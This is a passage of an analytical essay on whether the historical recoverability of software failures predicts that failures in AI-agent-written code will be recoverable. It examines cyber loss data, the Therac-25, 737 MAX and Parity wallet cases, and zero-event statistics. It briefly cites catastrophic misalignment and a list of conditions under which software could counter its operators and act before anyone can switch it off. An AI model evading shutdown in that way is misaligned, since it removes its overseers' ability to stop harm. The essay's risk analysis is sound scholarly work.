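# The argument that software failures have always been recoverable, and whether it holds for code written by AI agents

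## The argument and the terms it uses

Computer programs have always failed, sometimes at great cost, and people have generally got the affected services running again after large failures. Skeptics of catastrophic AI risk cite this record of outages, computer worms, bad updates and the year 2000 date bug as evidence that people will also be able to repair failures in code written by AI agents.

Written out in steps, the inference runs:

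1. No major software failure so far has been an unrecoverable catastrophe.
2. That record is a fair sample of the underlying risk.
3. Failures in agent-written code will resemble past failures.

Conclusion: the chance that a failure in agent-written code leads to an unrecoverable catastrophe is very low.

Premise 1 is a historical claim that anyone can check against the cases. Premise 2 is harder to check. A driver who has gone ten years without a crash may be careful or lucky, or may hardly have driven, and no one can tell which from the clean record alone. Premise 3 applies a judgement about software that people wrote, at human speed, to software that agents write. Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion could be false, because the argument is a forecast from experience and not a deduction. But because it relies on experience, the skeptic can make it without a theory of how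 AI systems work internally.

### What counts as recovery

Recovery means a return to working service through a restart, a rollback (putting the previous version back), restored data, a repair or a workaround. The word covers events of very different sizes. Suppose a hospital group pays its 6,000 staff with one payroll program, and an update makes the program crash on the evening before payday. If a technician rolls back the update and the program runs again within the hour, the program has recovered.

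The hospital group has not recovered, because before the crash the update overwrote the bank details of a third of the staff. Clerks restore a backup from two days earlier, re-enter the missing changes by hand and pay everyone an advance in the meantime. Ten days later all the wages are right, and the organisation has recovered as well. One nurse, though, could not pay a deposit in time and lost the flat she was about to rent, which is a smaller permanent loss.

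If the same program pays a third of the country's workforce and every copy fails on the same evening, the society's recovery depends on many things besides software, such as banks extending overdrafts, shops giving credit, and the government guaranteeing emergency payments until wages resume. Some employers may go bankrupt, but the society still recovers if people are again fed, paid and governed about as well as before.

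So recovery at one level does not guarantee recovery at another. A program can restart within minutes of doing irreversible damage, and a country can easily recover from a failure that destroys a company.

According to premise 1, there has never been an unrecoverable catastrophe, meaning society-wide harm after which the society's essential functions never return to their former level. Writers on software risk usually define "catastrophe" much less strictly. Tom Johansmeyer, who studies the economics of cyberattacks at the University of Kent, requires only $800 million in losses spread over many victims, and his *Rewriting History* (2026) lists twenty-four such events since 1998. James Lewis, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, requires mass casualties and destruction, and in CSIS's *Dismissing Cyber Catastrophe* (2020) he finds no cyberattack that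 qualifies. Covid-19 does qualify under his definition, although the societies it struck are still functioning. The meaning of "there has never been a software catastrophe" therefore depends on which definition the writer is using.

### Base rates and the choice of comparison

Skeptics need a base rate to turn premise 1 into a forecast. A base rate is how often an event has happened among comparable past cases, used as a starting estimate for the next case. The reference class is the set of past cases they choose as comparable. Exposure is the number of years, incidents or deployments in which the event could have happened. A count of zero over a small exposure is much weaker evidence than the same count over a large one.

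The choice of reference class can change the answer. Of Johansmeyer's twenty-four events, twenty-three are attacks by worms, viruses, ransomware gangs or data thieves. The other is the faulty update that the security company CrowdStrike sent to its customers in 2024. A bad change from a coding agent would look more like that update than like the attacks, so his figures, though the fullest of their kind, are only loosely relevant to agent-written code.

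Lewis uses a much broader set of examples when he writes about AI itself. In CSIS's *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom* he calls the fear of AI "the latest in a series of panics" that runs from forecasts of famine in the 1960s through overpopulation to peak oil. These examples are failed predictions rather than failed programs. He exempts nuclear war, which he grants was a real existential threat. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* goes over a similar list and likewise observes that civilisation is still standing, but adds that each prediction's own reasoning "should be evaluated apart from the broader trend". That seems right, because we may learn something about forecasters from the famine forecasts, but very little about whether clerks can restore a payroll database.

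### What coding agents do

A coding agent is an AI system that writes, changes, tests and runs software with limited human direction. Earlier assistants suggested a line or completed a function while a programmer typed. Kumari explains in *AI coding boom puts pressure on infrastructure as platforms expand capacity* that an agent takes an instruction, works across several files, runs tests and submits the result for review, and that one developer can run several agents at once. The best recent measure of volume comes from GitHub's *Octoverse* (2026), the annual report of the largest code-hosting platform. In September 2026 agents started more than 40% of pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code), up from 17% in March, according to Tom's Hardware's *GitHub says massive influx of AI-generated code*. The Japanese trade site @IT reported in *「Pythonは今年も2位」 いま人とAIが“最も使える”言語とは* that this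 came to about 110 million pull requests that month, and that 90% of them were merged into their projects within two weeks, compared with about 86% of pull requests with no detected agent. These figures measure the flow of new changes on one platform, not the share of the world's running software that agents wrote. Agents' share of pull requests also varies widely between industries. In a sample of public projects created since 2022, it was under 3% in health care, agriculture and mining.

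### How skeptics support the premises

The statistician William Briggs comes closest to making the whole argument in one place. In *AI Is Driving Many Crazy* (February 2026), he answers people who told him that nobody could switch AI off without everything crashing. He replies that switching it off would cause temporary delays, which are familiar to everyone. Internet outages happen all the time, he says, and air traffic control, airlines and the SWIFT payment network have all gone down, "yet we abide". He covers premise 3 in one line, saying that people have connected computer models to everything for years and that AI is "the same thing but with a different label".

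Being able to pull the plug supports Briggs's argument less when the subject is code written by AI agents. Switching off a coding agent stops it from writing more, but the programs it has already written keep running in hospitals and banks, and unplugging those would cause the outage. Whether people endure it depends on how fast they can put something else in place, and Briggs's only evidence about recovery is the list of past outages.

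Johansmeyer's loss data put the cost of the worst cyber events well below that of natural disasters. In *Why Natural Catastrophes Will Always Be Worse than Cyber Catastrophes*, Johansmeyer (2024) argues that cyber losses should stay low because of reversibility, meaning "how easy it is to undo the damage from an event". He compares two power cuts. Attackers who broke into Ukraine's grid in 2015 left 230,000 people without electricity for up to six hours. Hurricane Ida left 1.1 million people in Louisiana without it for more than a week, because crews had to replace over 22,000 poles and 5,261 transformers, each at a separate site in the wrecked landscape. Software failures usually leave physical equipment intact, and engineers can do much of the repair from a few places. In a later article, Johansmeyer describes reversibility as "a natural constraint" on losses.

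This is the best support for premise 2, because a mechanism gives some reason to think the quiet will last, whereas a count of quiet years might reflect luck. However, the claim is about damage that stays inside computers, and Johansmeyer draws it from cases in which backups, spare equipment and people who knew the systems were available. He also took his numbers largely from popular articles, and he calls them "imperfect, imperfectly collected, and imperfectly analyzed".

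Lewis's argument is about whole societies. He writes in *Dismissing Cyber Catastrophe* that catastrophe scenarios discount the resilience of modern economies, which offer an attacker many different targets and configurations, and in which people "quickly repair or rebuild". He bases this on the Strategic Bombing Survey, the American study of the effects of bombing in the Second World War. Prewar planners had expected civilian morale and production to collapse, but resistance hardened and factories resumed production. By this reasoning, if bombed cities could keep resisting and producing, a modern economy can cope with a software failure.

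The computer scientist Konstantine Arkoudas makes the fullest case for premise 3. In *AI Risks vs the Risks of Plain Bad Code*, he points out that ordinary software errors have done harm "on a scale that dwarfs any damage caused by AI technology", and argues that AI's novelty is not by itself a reason to treat it differently. He was writing about regulation, and before agents wrote much of anyone's code. Still, the burden of proof he describes is fair. Anyone who says that agent-written code will fail in a new way should name the difference and explain why it matters for recovery.

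The comparison with Y2K, when many people feared that programs storing the year as two digits would fail at the same time in 2000, has appeared in a headline. Kenneth Smith's November 2026 column was titled *The A.I. scare is the new Y2K, a new perspective*, with a milder line below it that the nation "needs to modernize, but safely".

Skeptics can also cite a careful academic argument that is similar to theirs but not the same. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to spread over decades, as electricity did. They recommend resilience as the main approach to catastrophic risk, using the scholars Marchant and Stevens's definition, "the capacity of a system to deal with harm". They call catastrophic misalignment (an advanced AI acting against its developers' or users' intent, with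 disastrous results) a "speculative" risk, meaning that nobody yet knows whether the true risk is zero. They are reassured by how organisations adopt technology. A system has to prove reliable in minor tasks before anyone trusts it with important ones, and they argue that an AI that took orders absurdly literally would fail that test early.

Narayanan and Kapoor write that there is "no useful reference class" for AI risk, which amounts to rejecting the base-rate argument, whichever side makes it. Resilience in their essay means building early warning systems, incident reporting and stronger defences before the harm arrives. They later stressed on their site, AI as Normal Technology, that "normal" was never meant to trivialise the task of adapting. In a slide on readiness for catastrophic risks, Narayanan sums up their position as "We have work to do but we're on track". So a skeptic can cite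 them to argue that societies can prepare to recover, but not that societies will recover without preparing.

### How much the skeptics conclude

"Very low" in the conclusion can mean several things, and some skeptics move between them without notice.

Some people say the catastrophe cannot happen. Briggs asks how a computer model could kill anybody and answers that "all we have to do is unplug it". Lewis, in his essay on AI, calls the existential threat "nonsense with no basis in fact". The absence of past catastrophes cannot prove that one is impossible, because people would also see none if the event were possible but rare. Proving that would require a barrier that works every time, and the only barrier Briggs offers is unplugging the computer.

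A more moderate skeptic holds that the catastrophe is possible but unlikely enough to ignore. Johansmeyer argues this about a scenario from the insurance market Lloyd's of London, in which an attack on the financial system costs the world $3.5 trillion over five years. That would be more than ten times the total for all the cyber catastrophes he had counted, and he argues that hedging against it would divert resources from better uses. But whether to ignore a risk depends on the size of the loss as well as the odds. Even if a chance is small enough to ignore for a loss that a country would absorb in five years, it may be too large to ignore for a loss from which the country would never recover. Johansmeyer still calls for more spending on resilience and recovery in *Rewriting History*, on the grounds that some attacks will always get through and that the losses "can be absorbed".

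The most modest version of the argument puts the burden of proof on whoever predicts a catastrophe. In *Dismissing Cyber Catastrophe*, Lewis concedes that past performance may not predict the future, but he says that after 25 years without a catastrophic cyberattack, people should invoke the idea of catastrophe "cautiously, if at all". This version is the easiest to defend, since the skeptic doesn't have to commit to a number, but also the easiest to answer, since the other side can meet the burden of proof.

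The futurist David Wood (2023), in *What are the minimum conditions for software global catastrophe?*, lists conditions under which software could cause a global disaster. They include access to physical means of harm, behaviour that people fail to anticipate, and enough speed or stealth to do the damage before anyone can switch the software off. Wood argues that the burden of proof is on those who dismiss the danger, who should show that at least one of the conditions will never hold, for instance because failsafe mechanisms will be utterly reliable. His list describes software that works against its operators, and one of his conditions is that it can anticipate and counter what people do. A defective payroll program does neither, but the condition about speed still applies, because an ordinary bug can also do its damage before a technician can switch the program off.

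### Where the objections fall

Critics of premise 1 object that some losses from software failures were permanent. Software faults have killed patients and destroyed records, and some of the businesses they hit never reopened. These losses are too small to meet the definition of an unrecoverable catastrophe, so the premise can still be true. But they are strong evidence against the looser slogan that software failures are always recoverable.

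Premise 2 attracts the most objections. Modern societies have depended on software for only a few decades, which may be too short a time for the count of zero to support much confidence. Selection effects, the biases that arise because people are less likely to observe or record some outcomes than others, may also have left the record incomplete. Nobody would be left to record the worst outcome, and companies have little reason to publish a near miss, an event that stopped short of severe harm through a late intervention or luck. If programmers repaired the dangerous date code before 2000, the calm that followed is evidence about repaired systems and does not support fix on failure, the policy of repairing software only after it breaks. Control Global's *A critical look at the CSIS Report "Dismissing Cyber Catastrophe"* (2020) also replies to Lewis that it is "imprudent to infer from peacetime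 precedents" what attackers would do in a war.

The objections to premise 3 concern correlated failures, which are failures that occur together more often than they would if they were independent. One source is a common-mode fault, a single shared defect or cause that makes several systems fail on the same input or event. If a handful of AI models write much of the world's new code, one model's recurring mistake could appear in thousands of unrelated programs. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves warn that when many applications rely on the same model, an attacker can exploit its vulnerabilities across all of them, and they point to the worms that spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s.

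Another objection to premise 3 is that even if the bugs are ordinary, people may not be able to repair them. The technician in the payroll example restored the program within an hour because a sound earlier version existed, someone on the staff understood the system, and no other hospital needed the same technician that night.

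## Which software failures were recovered and which were not

Premise 1 would be false if even one society had permanently lost its essential functions because of a software failure. We can look for such a case by checking what people got back after the worst failures on record. Johansmeyer's *Rewriting History* is the best place to start, but almost all of its events are attacks, and he measured losses in dollars. We need other sources for the accidents in which software killed people or locked up their savings.

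### The most expensive failures

Johansmeyer began with sixteen events from his earlier work, searched the internet for more, and used each list of costly viruses he found to look for others, until new sources added little. He admits that his threshold of $800 million, in 2025 dollars, is close to arbitrary. A threshold of $1 billion would have excluded two events, the Sasser worm and the CryptoLocker ransomware, and smaller events get too little press coverage for anyone to estimate their cost. Twenty-four events qualified, the latest in 2024, and he found ninety-three estimates of their cost from twenty sources.

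The figures in his final list add up to about $356 billion in 2025 dollars, an average of $14.8 billion per event. His subtotals by type of evidence come to $378 billion, which gives some idea of how rough the numbers are. The ten largest events make up 90% of the $356 billion:

| Event | Year | Published estimates, in billions of dollars at the time | Johansmeyer's figure, in billions of 2025 dollars |
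|---|---|---|---|
| SoBig | 2003 | 30 to 37.1 | 73.0 |
| MyDoom | 2004 | 4 to 38.5 | 72.8 |
| Klez | 2001 | 9 to 19.8 | 39.6 |
| ILOVEYOU | 2000 | 7.7 to 15 | 32.3 |
| Yaha | 2003 | 11.1 (one estimate) | 21.7 |
| Swen | 2003 | 9.2 to 10.4 | 18.1 |
| Minmail | 2003 | 8.9 (one estimate) | 17.5 |
| StormWorm | 2007 | 10 (one estimate) | 17.5 |
| Conficker | 2008 | 9 to 9.1 | 15.9 |
| NotPetya | 2017 | 3 to 57 | 13.0 |

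SoBig and MyDoom, two worms that spread by e-mail, account for about 41% of the total losses. Fourteen of the twenty-four events, and 82% of the losses, fall between 1998 and 2004, and no event since 2009 has cost as much as the average. Johansmeyer suggests that security improved as the internet matured. The decline is useful to skeptics because the world came to depend far more on software over the same years.

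But the trend depends partly on how he chose between rival estimates. When estimates agreed, he used the shared figure, but warned that websites may have copied it from each other. When they disagreed, he used the source he found most credible, which for the early worms was usually Mi2g, a security firm whose critics accused it of spreading fear. He therefore listed Klez at $18.9 billion, compared with about $9 billion in other sources, and SoBig at $37 billion, compared with $30 billion in others.

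Johansmeyer tended to choose low estimates for recent events. MOVEit was a mass theft of data through a file-transfer program in 2023. Analysts had estimated its cost at between $9.9 billion and $15.8 billion by multiplying the number of stolen records by a standard cost of $165 each. Johansmeyer noticed that this method implied a loss of nearly 80% of annual premiums for one small reinsurance company. He asked several insurers, who all thought the true total was below $1 billion, so he used $1 billion. He also took the lower of two estimates for the CrowdStrike outage.

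Each of these decisions seems reasonable, but together they make the decline look steeper. With the lowest published estimates for the four largest early worms and the highest for MOVEit and CrowdStrike, a little over two-thirds of the losses still fall before 2005. So the decline is probably real, but its exact size is uncertain.

Some entries are weaker still. For the Chernobyl virus of 1998, he had a single source, which gave a range from $250 million to "several billion". He read "several" as two, the lowest number that fits the plural, picked $1 billion as a rough middle, and called the result "loosely ring-fenced guesswork". For NotPetya, he rejected estimates of $3 billion and $57 billion, both from the same study, and used the White House's figure of $10 billion.

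He thinks most of the errors are overestimates, since security vendors and publishers gain from alarming numbers. If he is right, the true losses were even smaller, which would strengthen the skeptics' case. However, he used only public sources, and says researchers with access to classified or commercial data could reach very different conclusions.

### Why most of the damage could be undone

Johansmeyer compared the losses in an earlier version of his list, $310 billion from twenty-one events, with the reinsurance company Swiss Re's figures for natural disasters. Natural disasters cost about $4.3 trillion between 1998 and 2021, nearly fourteen times as much. The WannaCry ransomware infected computers in around 150 countries and cost $4 billion, while Hurricane Ian, which mostly struck Florida and the Carolinas, cost around $100 billion.

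Newer figures show the same pattern. Johansmeyer (2025), in *Putting the Cyber Threat in Perspective*, estimates that the four cyber events of 2023 and 2024 cost $8 billion to $10 billion in total, while natural disasters cost $280 billion in 2023 and $318 billion in 2024. Johansmeyer's *Recent cyber catastrophes show an intensifying trend* also gives a total of $5.7 billion for the same four events, but either total is far less than the cost of natural disasters.

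The comparison somewhat understates cyber losses, because the cyber total covers only large events with many victims. For example, Johansmeyer leaves out the data breach at the credit agency Equifax, which cost $1.4 billion, because it hit only one company. His total also omits nearly all ordinary bugs that no attacker exploited. His figures are therefore a poor guide to the total worldwide cost of bad software, but they show that losses from single events have stayed well within what rich countries can absorb.

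Johansmeyer attributes the gap to reversibility. Unlike a power line, a program can be copied exactly at almost no cost. If a failure corrupts the running copy, engineers can overwrite it with a good one, and if the same fault hits thousands of customers, the vendor can write one repair and send it to all of them. An outage costs more the longer it lasts, so a quick repair also limits the financial loss.

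*How Reversibility Differentiates Cyber from Kinetic Warfare* (Johansmeyer, 2023) applies this idea to two attacks on energy companies. Colonial Pipeline, which carries fuel to the eastern United States, was working again within five days of a cyberattack in May 2021. The Syvash wind farm in Ukraine, which a missile struck in 2022, was still out of service nine months later, and nobody knew when it would return. But the two cases differ in more than the type of weapon. The attackers reached Colonial's business computers, and the company itself shut down the pipeline as a precaution, so it had no damaged pumps to replace. The wind farm was in a war zone. The comparison shows how fast an operator can recover when nothing physical is broken, but not what happens when software causes physical damage.

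Installing a clean copy of a program cannot undo what the program did outside the computer before it stopped, and the copy is useless if nobody has the authority to install it.

The dataset is indirect evidence for premise 1, because it records what events cost but not whether every victim got their data, money or health back. Still, Johansmeyer concludes that no cyberattack in twenty-five years has changed a society, and adds in *Lights Out* (2025) that no attack on the power grid has plunged a society into darkness and civil unrest, as many people fear. We can accept this even though the data are poor, because a search of the press would hardly miss an event big enough to stop a society, though it could easily miss a permanent loss to one hospital patient.

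### The Therac-25 overdoses

The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled radiation therapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL). Leveson and Turner (1993) reconstructed its history from lawsuits and government files in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*. Hospitals had installed eleven of the machines, and patients received massive overdoses in six known accidents between June 1985 and January 1987. Some died and others were seriously injured. No attacker was involved, so the case is closer to a coding agent's mistake than the worms are.

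Leveson and Turner had the most information about two accidents at a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas. In March 1986 an experienced operator typed "x" for X-ray where she meant "e" for electron, moved the cursor back up to correct it, and turned on the beam. One part of the program had already read the first entry and begun setting the machine's magnets, which took about eight seconds. She finished the correction within that time, and that part of the program did not check the entry again. Another part, running at the same time, positioned the machine's turntable according to the corrected entry. Programmers call this a race condition because the result depends on which task gets to the shared data first.

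The machine fired with settings that did not match each other. The doctor had prescribed 180 rads (a unit of radiation dose) for the session, but later simulations suggested that the patient received between 16,500 and 25,000 in less than a second, on a spot about a centimetre across. The screen showed "Malfunction 54", which the manual did not explain, and indicated that the dose had been too low. The operator was used to harmless pauses, so she pressed the key to proceed, and the machine fired again. The video monitor was unplugged and the intercom was broken that day, so she learned that something was wrong only when the patient pounded on the door. He died five months later.

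The centre kept treating other patients with the machine for the rest of the day. AECL's engineers ran tests, could not reproduce the error and reportedly said that an overdose was impossible. The machine went back into service on 7 April, so the service had recovered, but the fault was still in the program. Four days later the same operator made the same quick correction, and a second man received an overdose and died from it within three weeks.

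Nobody could repair the fault until someone recognised it. At a hospital in Yakima, Washington, staff were so puzzled by the striped burns on a patient's hip that they X-rayed her heating pad to see whether its wires matched the pattern. AECL had told them that the machine could not have caused the burns and that there were apparently no other cases. In Tyler, the hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, worked with the operator and practised her keystrokes until he was fast enough to trigger the error at will. No authority ever officially investigated the accidents, as Leveson notes in *Medical Devices*, so the public knows only part of how AECL developed the software.

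The older Therac-20 had the same bug, but there it was only a nuisance because independent protective circuits stopped the beam from turning on. At a radiation therapy school in Chicago, the bug blew fuses whenever a new class of students began making typing mistakes. AECL relied on software for much of this protection in the Therac-25, and its 1983 safety analysis of the machine left out programming errors.

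In February 1987 American and Canadian regulators told hospitals to stop routine treatment with the Therac-25, and AECL revised its repair plan five times before adding hardware safeguards. The hospitals and the manufacturer eventually recovered, and radiation therapy as a whole was never in danger, but the fixes came too late for the patients who died.

### The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes

The software behind the Boeing 737 MAX crashes did what its designers had specified. Boeing had added a system called MCAS, which pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air. MCAS used only one of the plane's two such sensors at a time, and it could push the nose down repeatedly.

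On 29 October 2018, a false sensor reading on Lion Air Flight 610 triggered MCAS, the Boeing 737 MAX software that automatically pushes the plane's nose down. The pilots struggled to counter it until the plane crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. The same thing happened on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 on 10 March 2019, and all 157 people on board died.

A crew could recover from this failure in the air if they understood it in time. The day before the Lion Air crash, other pilots had met the same fault on the same aircraft, cut the power to the motor MCAS was driving, and landed safely. But Boeing had not explained MCAS in the pilots' manuals, and the next crew did not find the remedy. The Ethiopian pilots knew the procedure and cut the power, but by then the plane was flying too fast for them to move the controls back by hand, and they turned the motor on again.

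Regulators around the world grounded the aircraft within days of the second crash. Boeing could not simply remove MCAS and go back to an earlier version, because it had added the system to make the new plane handle like the older 737s. It rewrote the software to compare both sensors and act only once each time they detected the problem. The US Federal Aviation Administration cleared the plane to fly again in November 2020, after twenty months. This was a very slow recovery for a software fault compared with Colonial Pipeline's five days, mainly because Boeing had to convince regulators that the repair was safe. Airlines kept flying with other aircraft in the meantime.

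The 737 MAX returned to service and air travel continued throughout, but the 346 deaths cannot be reversed. Neither this case nor the Therac-25 is among Johansmeyer's events, and it is unclear what a dollar figure for either would add.

### The frozen Parity wallets

Nobody was hurt in the Parity case, and a perfect copy of the lost program still exists. Parity Technologies made digital wallets for ether, the currency of Ethereum, a ledger that many computers keep in sync. Companies and groups used its "multi-signature" wallets, in which several owners have to approve a payment. These wallets all relied on one shared program, called a library, to carry out their instructions. The library was stored at a fixed address on the ledger.

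Parity had never run the library's set-up function, so anyone could run it and become the library's owner. According to the law firm Proskauer, a GitHub user had pointed this out in August 2017 and recommended a simple precaution, which Parity did not take. In November an anonymous user called devops199 ran the function, took ownership and triggered the library's self-destruct command. "I accidentally killed it," the user wrote in a GitHub bug report titled *anyone can kill your contract*, but some of the wallets' owners call the incident an attack.

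About 587 wallets holding 513,774 ether stopped working, according to CoinDesk's *The New Last-Ditch Effort to Unfreeze a $260 Million Ethereum Fortune*. Early estimates put the loss at $150 million to $280 million, Fortune (2017) reported. By March 2019 the price of ether had fallen, and the same coins were worth a little more than $62 million, according to Wieczner (2019) in *Ethereum Fork Could Help Restore Frozen Parity Cryptocurrency*.

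By Johansmeyer's reasoning, this should have been an easy repair. Anyone can read the deleted code in the ledger's history, and engineers could put it back at the old address with a few lines of code, without moving any money. But no company or technician can do this alone. The people who run Ethereum would have to adopt a new version of its rules together, a change called a hard fork. They had done so in 2016, when they moved 3.6 million ether to reverse a theft from an investment fund called The DAO.

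In 2018 a proposal known as EIP-999 asked the Ethereum community to restore Parity's library. A developer quoted by CoinDesk supported it because the cost was low, the owners were clear and the money was definitely stuck. Opponents worried about the precedent, since many other people had lost ether through mistakes. One critic in the forum discussion of *EIP-999* argued that deciding case by case meant "picking winners and losers" and would invite bribery, because Parity had a lot to gain and could afford to pay for support. The proposal failed. *EIP-867* (Phifer, Levy and Youngblom, 2018) had suggested a standard format for all such requests so that the community could judge them consistently, but it stalled too.

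The owners are still trying to restore their frozen wallets. *EIP-XXXX*, a draft their supporters posted after November 2025, would set a general rule for restoring any shared library that an outsider had destroyed in this way, provided that enough of the affected owners agreed. The supporters warn that planned changes to how Ethereum stores code will complicate the repair, and that a later clean-up of inactive accounts could remove the frozen wallets. When one reader suggested a brute-force search for a way to place new code at the old address, the supporters replied that even a million processors would need vastly longer than the age of the universe.

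After nine years, the loss is therefore permanent in practice, although a vote could still reverse it. Almost everything else recovered. Ethereum kept running, Parity switched its new wallets to different code, and the network has since restricted the self-destruct command so that this kind of fault cannot recur. The owners had a technical fix but lacked the agreement of thousands of strangers, many of whom had good reasons to refuse.

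### The version of premise 1 that survives

These three losses stayed small on the scale of a society because few people depended on the systems or because there were alternatives, not because the losses could be reversed. The Therac-25 harmed only six people, partly because there were only eleven machines. Airlines could cope with the grounding of the 737 MAX because they had other planes, and the Parity fault froze one company's wallets on a network that could run without them. If many more people had depended on any of these systems, with nothing to replace it, the same kind of defect could have done much more permanent damage.

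Even so, premise 1 holds in a limited form. No software failure has yet caused a permanent loss to a whole society, but many have caused permanent losses to people and organisations within one.

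## What a record with no unrecoverable catastrophe can show

If no software failure has ever permanently crippled a society, the observed frequency of such catastrophes is zero. The true risk could still be well above zero, just as a surgeon who has never lost a patient may lose one next week. Simple statistical methods can show how high a risk could be despite a clean record. These methods assume that someone would have survived to count any catastrophe that occurred. Even so, they support the skeptics' case less than one might expect.

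### The rule of three

Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is the same number, p, every year, and that one year has no influence on the next. The chance of a safe year is 1 − p, and the chance of n safe years in a row is (1 − p)^n. The larger p is, the luckier a long clean run would have to be. By convention, statisticians rule out any p so large that it would produce a clean run less than 5% of the time. The largest value left is the solution of

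(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p is about 3/n.

Hanley and Lippman-Hand explained this "rule of three" to doctors in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* (1983). Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues urged surgeons to remember it whenever they read of a complication rate of zero, in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995). Smith, Winkler and Fryback wrote in *The First Positive* (2000) that the rule agrees with the exact answer to the nearest percentage point once n is above 30.

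If we start counting in the mid-1970s, software has gone about fifty years without causing an unrecoverable catastrophe. The rule of three (3 divided by the number of years) gives a 95% upper bound of 6% on the annual probability of one, and the exact equation gives 5.8%. At 5.8% a year, the chance of at least one unrecoverable catastrophe in the next ten years is about 45%, and the fifty-year record is compatible with a risk that high.

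The 45% is an upper bound, the highest risk that the data fail to rule out, and the data fit every lower value even better. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) returns to an example from the 1983 article. Radiologists have long used a contrast agent that causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients. None of the first 167 patients given a new agent has a reaction. By the rule of three, the new agent's risk is at most 1.8%. That bound is twelve times the old agent's rate, but nobody should conclude from 167 patients without a reaction that the new agent is twelve times as dangerous.

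The difference mattered personally to one of these statisticians, Smith, whose newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in an experimental screening programme, after about 13,000 correct negatives. Using the rule-of-three bound as the test's false-positive rate gave a 1.8% chance that she had the disorder, while a rate of zero made it certain. The three statisticians' own best estimate of the rate, which drew on what medical experts knew about the test, gave 5.3%. They concluded that it is better to be candid than conservative, because the deliberately pessimistic false-positive rate had made the chance of the disorder look too small.

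### Laplace's estimate

To get an estimate instead of a bound, we have to state what we believed about p before seeing any data. Laplace assumed a uniform prior, which treats every value of p between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After n clean years, his rule of succession gives a 1/(n + 2) chance of the event in the next year. For fifty years that is 1/52, or 1.9%. The chance of ten more clean years is 51/52 × 52/53 × … × 60/61, which simplifies to 51/61, so the chance of at least one catastrophe in that decade is 10/61, or about 16%.

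| Clean years so far | Upper bound for one year | Upper bound for ten years | Laplace's estimate for next year | Laplace's estimate for ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 63% | 3.1% | 24% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 45% | 1.9% | 16% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 26% | 1.0% | 9% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3% | 0.1% | 1% |

The row for thirty years is there because someone could reasonably start the count with the spread of the internet in the 1990s.

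Laplace's estimate depends heavily on his prior, which gives even odds that the annual risk is above 50%. That is odd here, because hardly anyone ever thought software was more likely than not to ruin a society each year. Another standard prior, which statisticians also call neutral, puts the risk at about 1% for next year and 9% for the decade. Winkler and colleagues point out that when no events have been observed, supposedly neutral priors can give very different answers, so no analysis of this kind is fully objective.

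Both methods also assume that the risk is constant. Few people depended on computers in the 1970s, so fifty calendar years probably contain far fewer than fifty years of exposure at today's level of dependence. But if engineers have become better at preventing and repairing failures, including the early years makes the present risk look higher than it is.

Treating each quiet year as separate evidence also assumes that the years are independent. If they were quiet largely for one shared reason, such as the absence of an all-out war between countries with strong cyber forces, they are closer to one long trial than to fifty separate ones. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) shows how much this can matter for safety software, such as a system that protects a nuclear reactor. If tests are independent,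 an assessor needs between 10,000 and 100,000 tests without a failure to be 99% confident that the system fails less than once in 10,000 demands. If the results are perfectly correlated, a system that misses this target can still have up to a 99.99% chance of passing every test, however many the assessor runs.

Salako and Zhao also modelled an assessor who gave positive correlation just a 5% chance. On the most cautious reading of that assessor's beliefs, confidence rose with the first clean tests but then fell towards zero, because a very long clean run began to suggest that the tests were too easy or that the checking program was missing failures. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, repeat the warning that small departures from independence can have a large effect.

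According to *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), confidence can keep growing if the assessor has reason to think the system might contain no faults. A skeptic's confidence could grow in the same way if they could point to a barrier that always stops a catastrophe. Without such a barrier, the skeptic needs other evidence to rule out the worrying explanations for the absence of catastrophes.

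### Choosing what to count

So far we have counted years, but we could also count large incidents. Johansmeyer's list has twenty-four, and none was an unrecoverable catastrophe, which puts an upper bound of about 12% on the chance per incident. Or we could count releases, meaning new versions of programs that people put into use. If there had been ten million releases in fifty years, or 200,000 a year, the bound per release would be 3 in 10 million.

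These figures are consistent, since multiplying the bound per release by 200,000 releases a year gives about 6% a year. They give different forecasts only if the number of releases per year changes. If next year brings ten times as many releases as the average year so far, the bound per release allows a 45% chance of catastrophe that year, while the bound per year stays at 5.8%. To choose between them, we have to know whether the danger grows with the number of releases or with time, and we can't learn that from a record with no catastrophes. Coding agents make the choice matter more because they increase the number of changes so quickly.

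Whether the record of past software failures applies to code written by AI agents is one form of the reference class problem. Any event belongs to many sets of past cases, these sets can have different base rates, and the data don't determine which set is the right one. A faulty update written by an agent is a software release, a product defect, an action by an AI system and an event in 2026. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993), the software reliability specialists Littlewood and Strigini considered whether a good record with old programs is evidence that a new one will be reliable. They wrote that this argument works only if the old and new products are very similar, and that nobody has a convincing measure of similarity for software. They asked, for example, how much we can learn from experience with automatic landing systems about software that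 controls an aircraft throughout its flight.

Engineers have rules for "proven-in-use" arguments, which apply a clean record to a new setting. *Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments* (Schäbe and Braband, 2015) quotes a European standard that recommends a million hours of operation for the most critical systems, along with at least two years' experience with different equipment and detailed records of even minor changes. The record skeptics cite easily has enough hours, but it lacks careful documentation of changes and mixes programs that have little in common.

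### Past false alarms and rival comparisons

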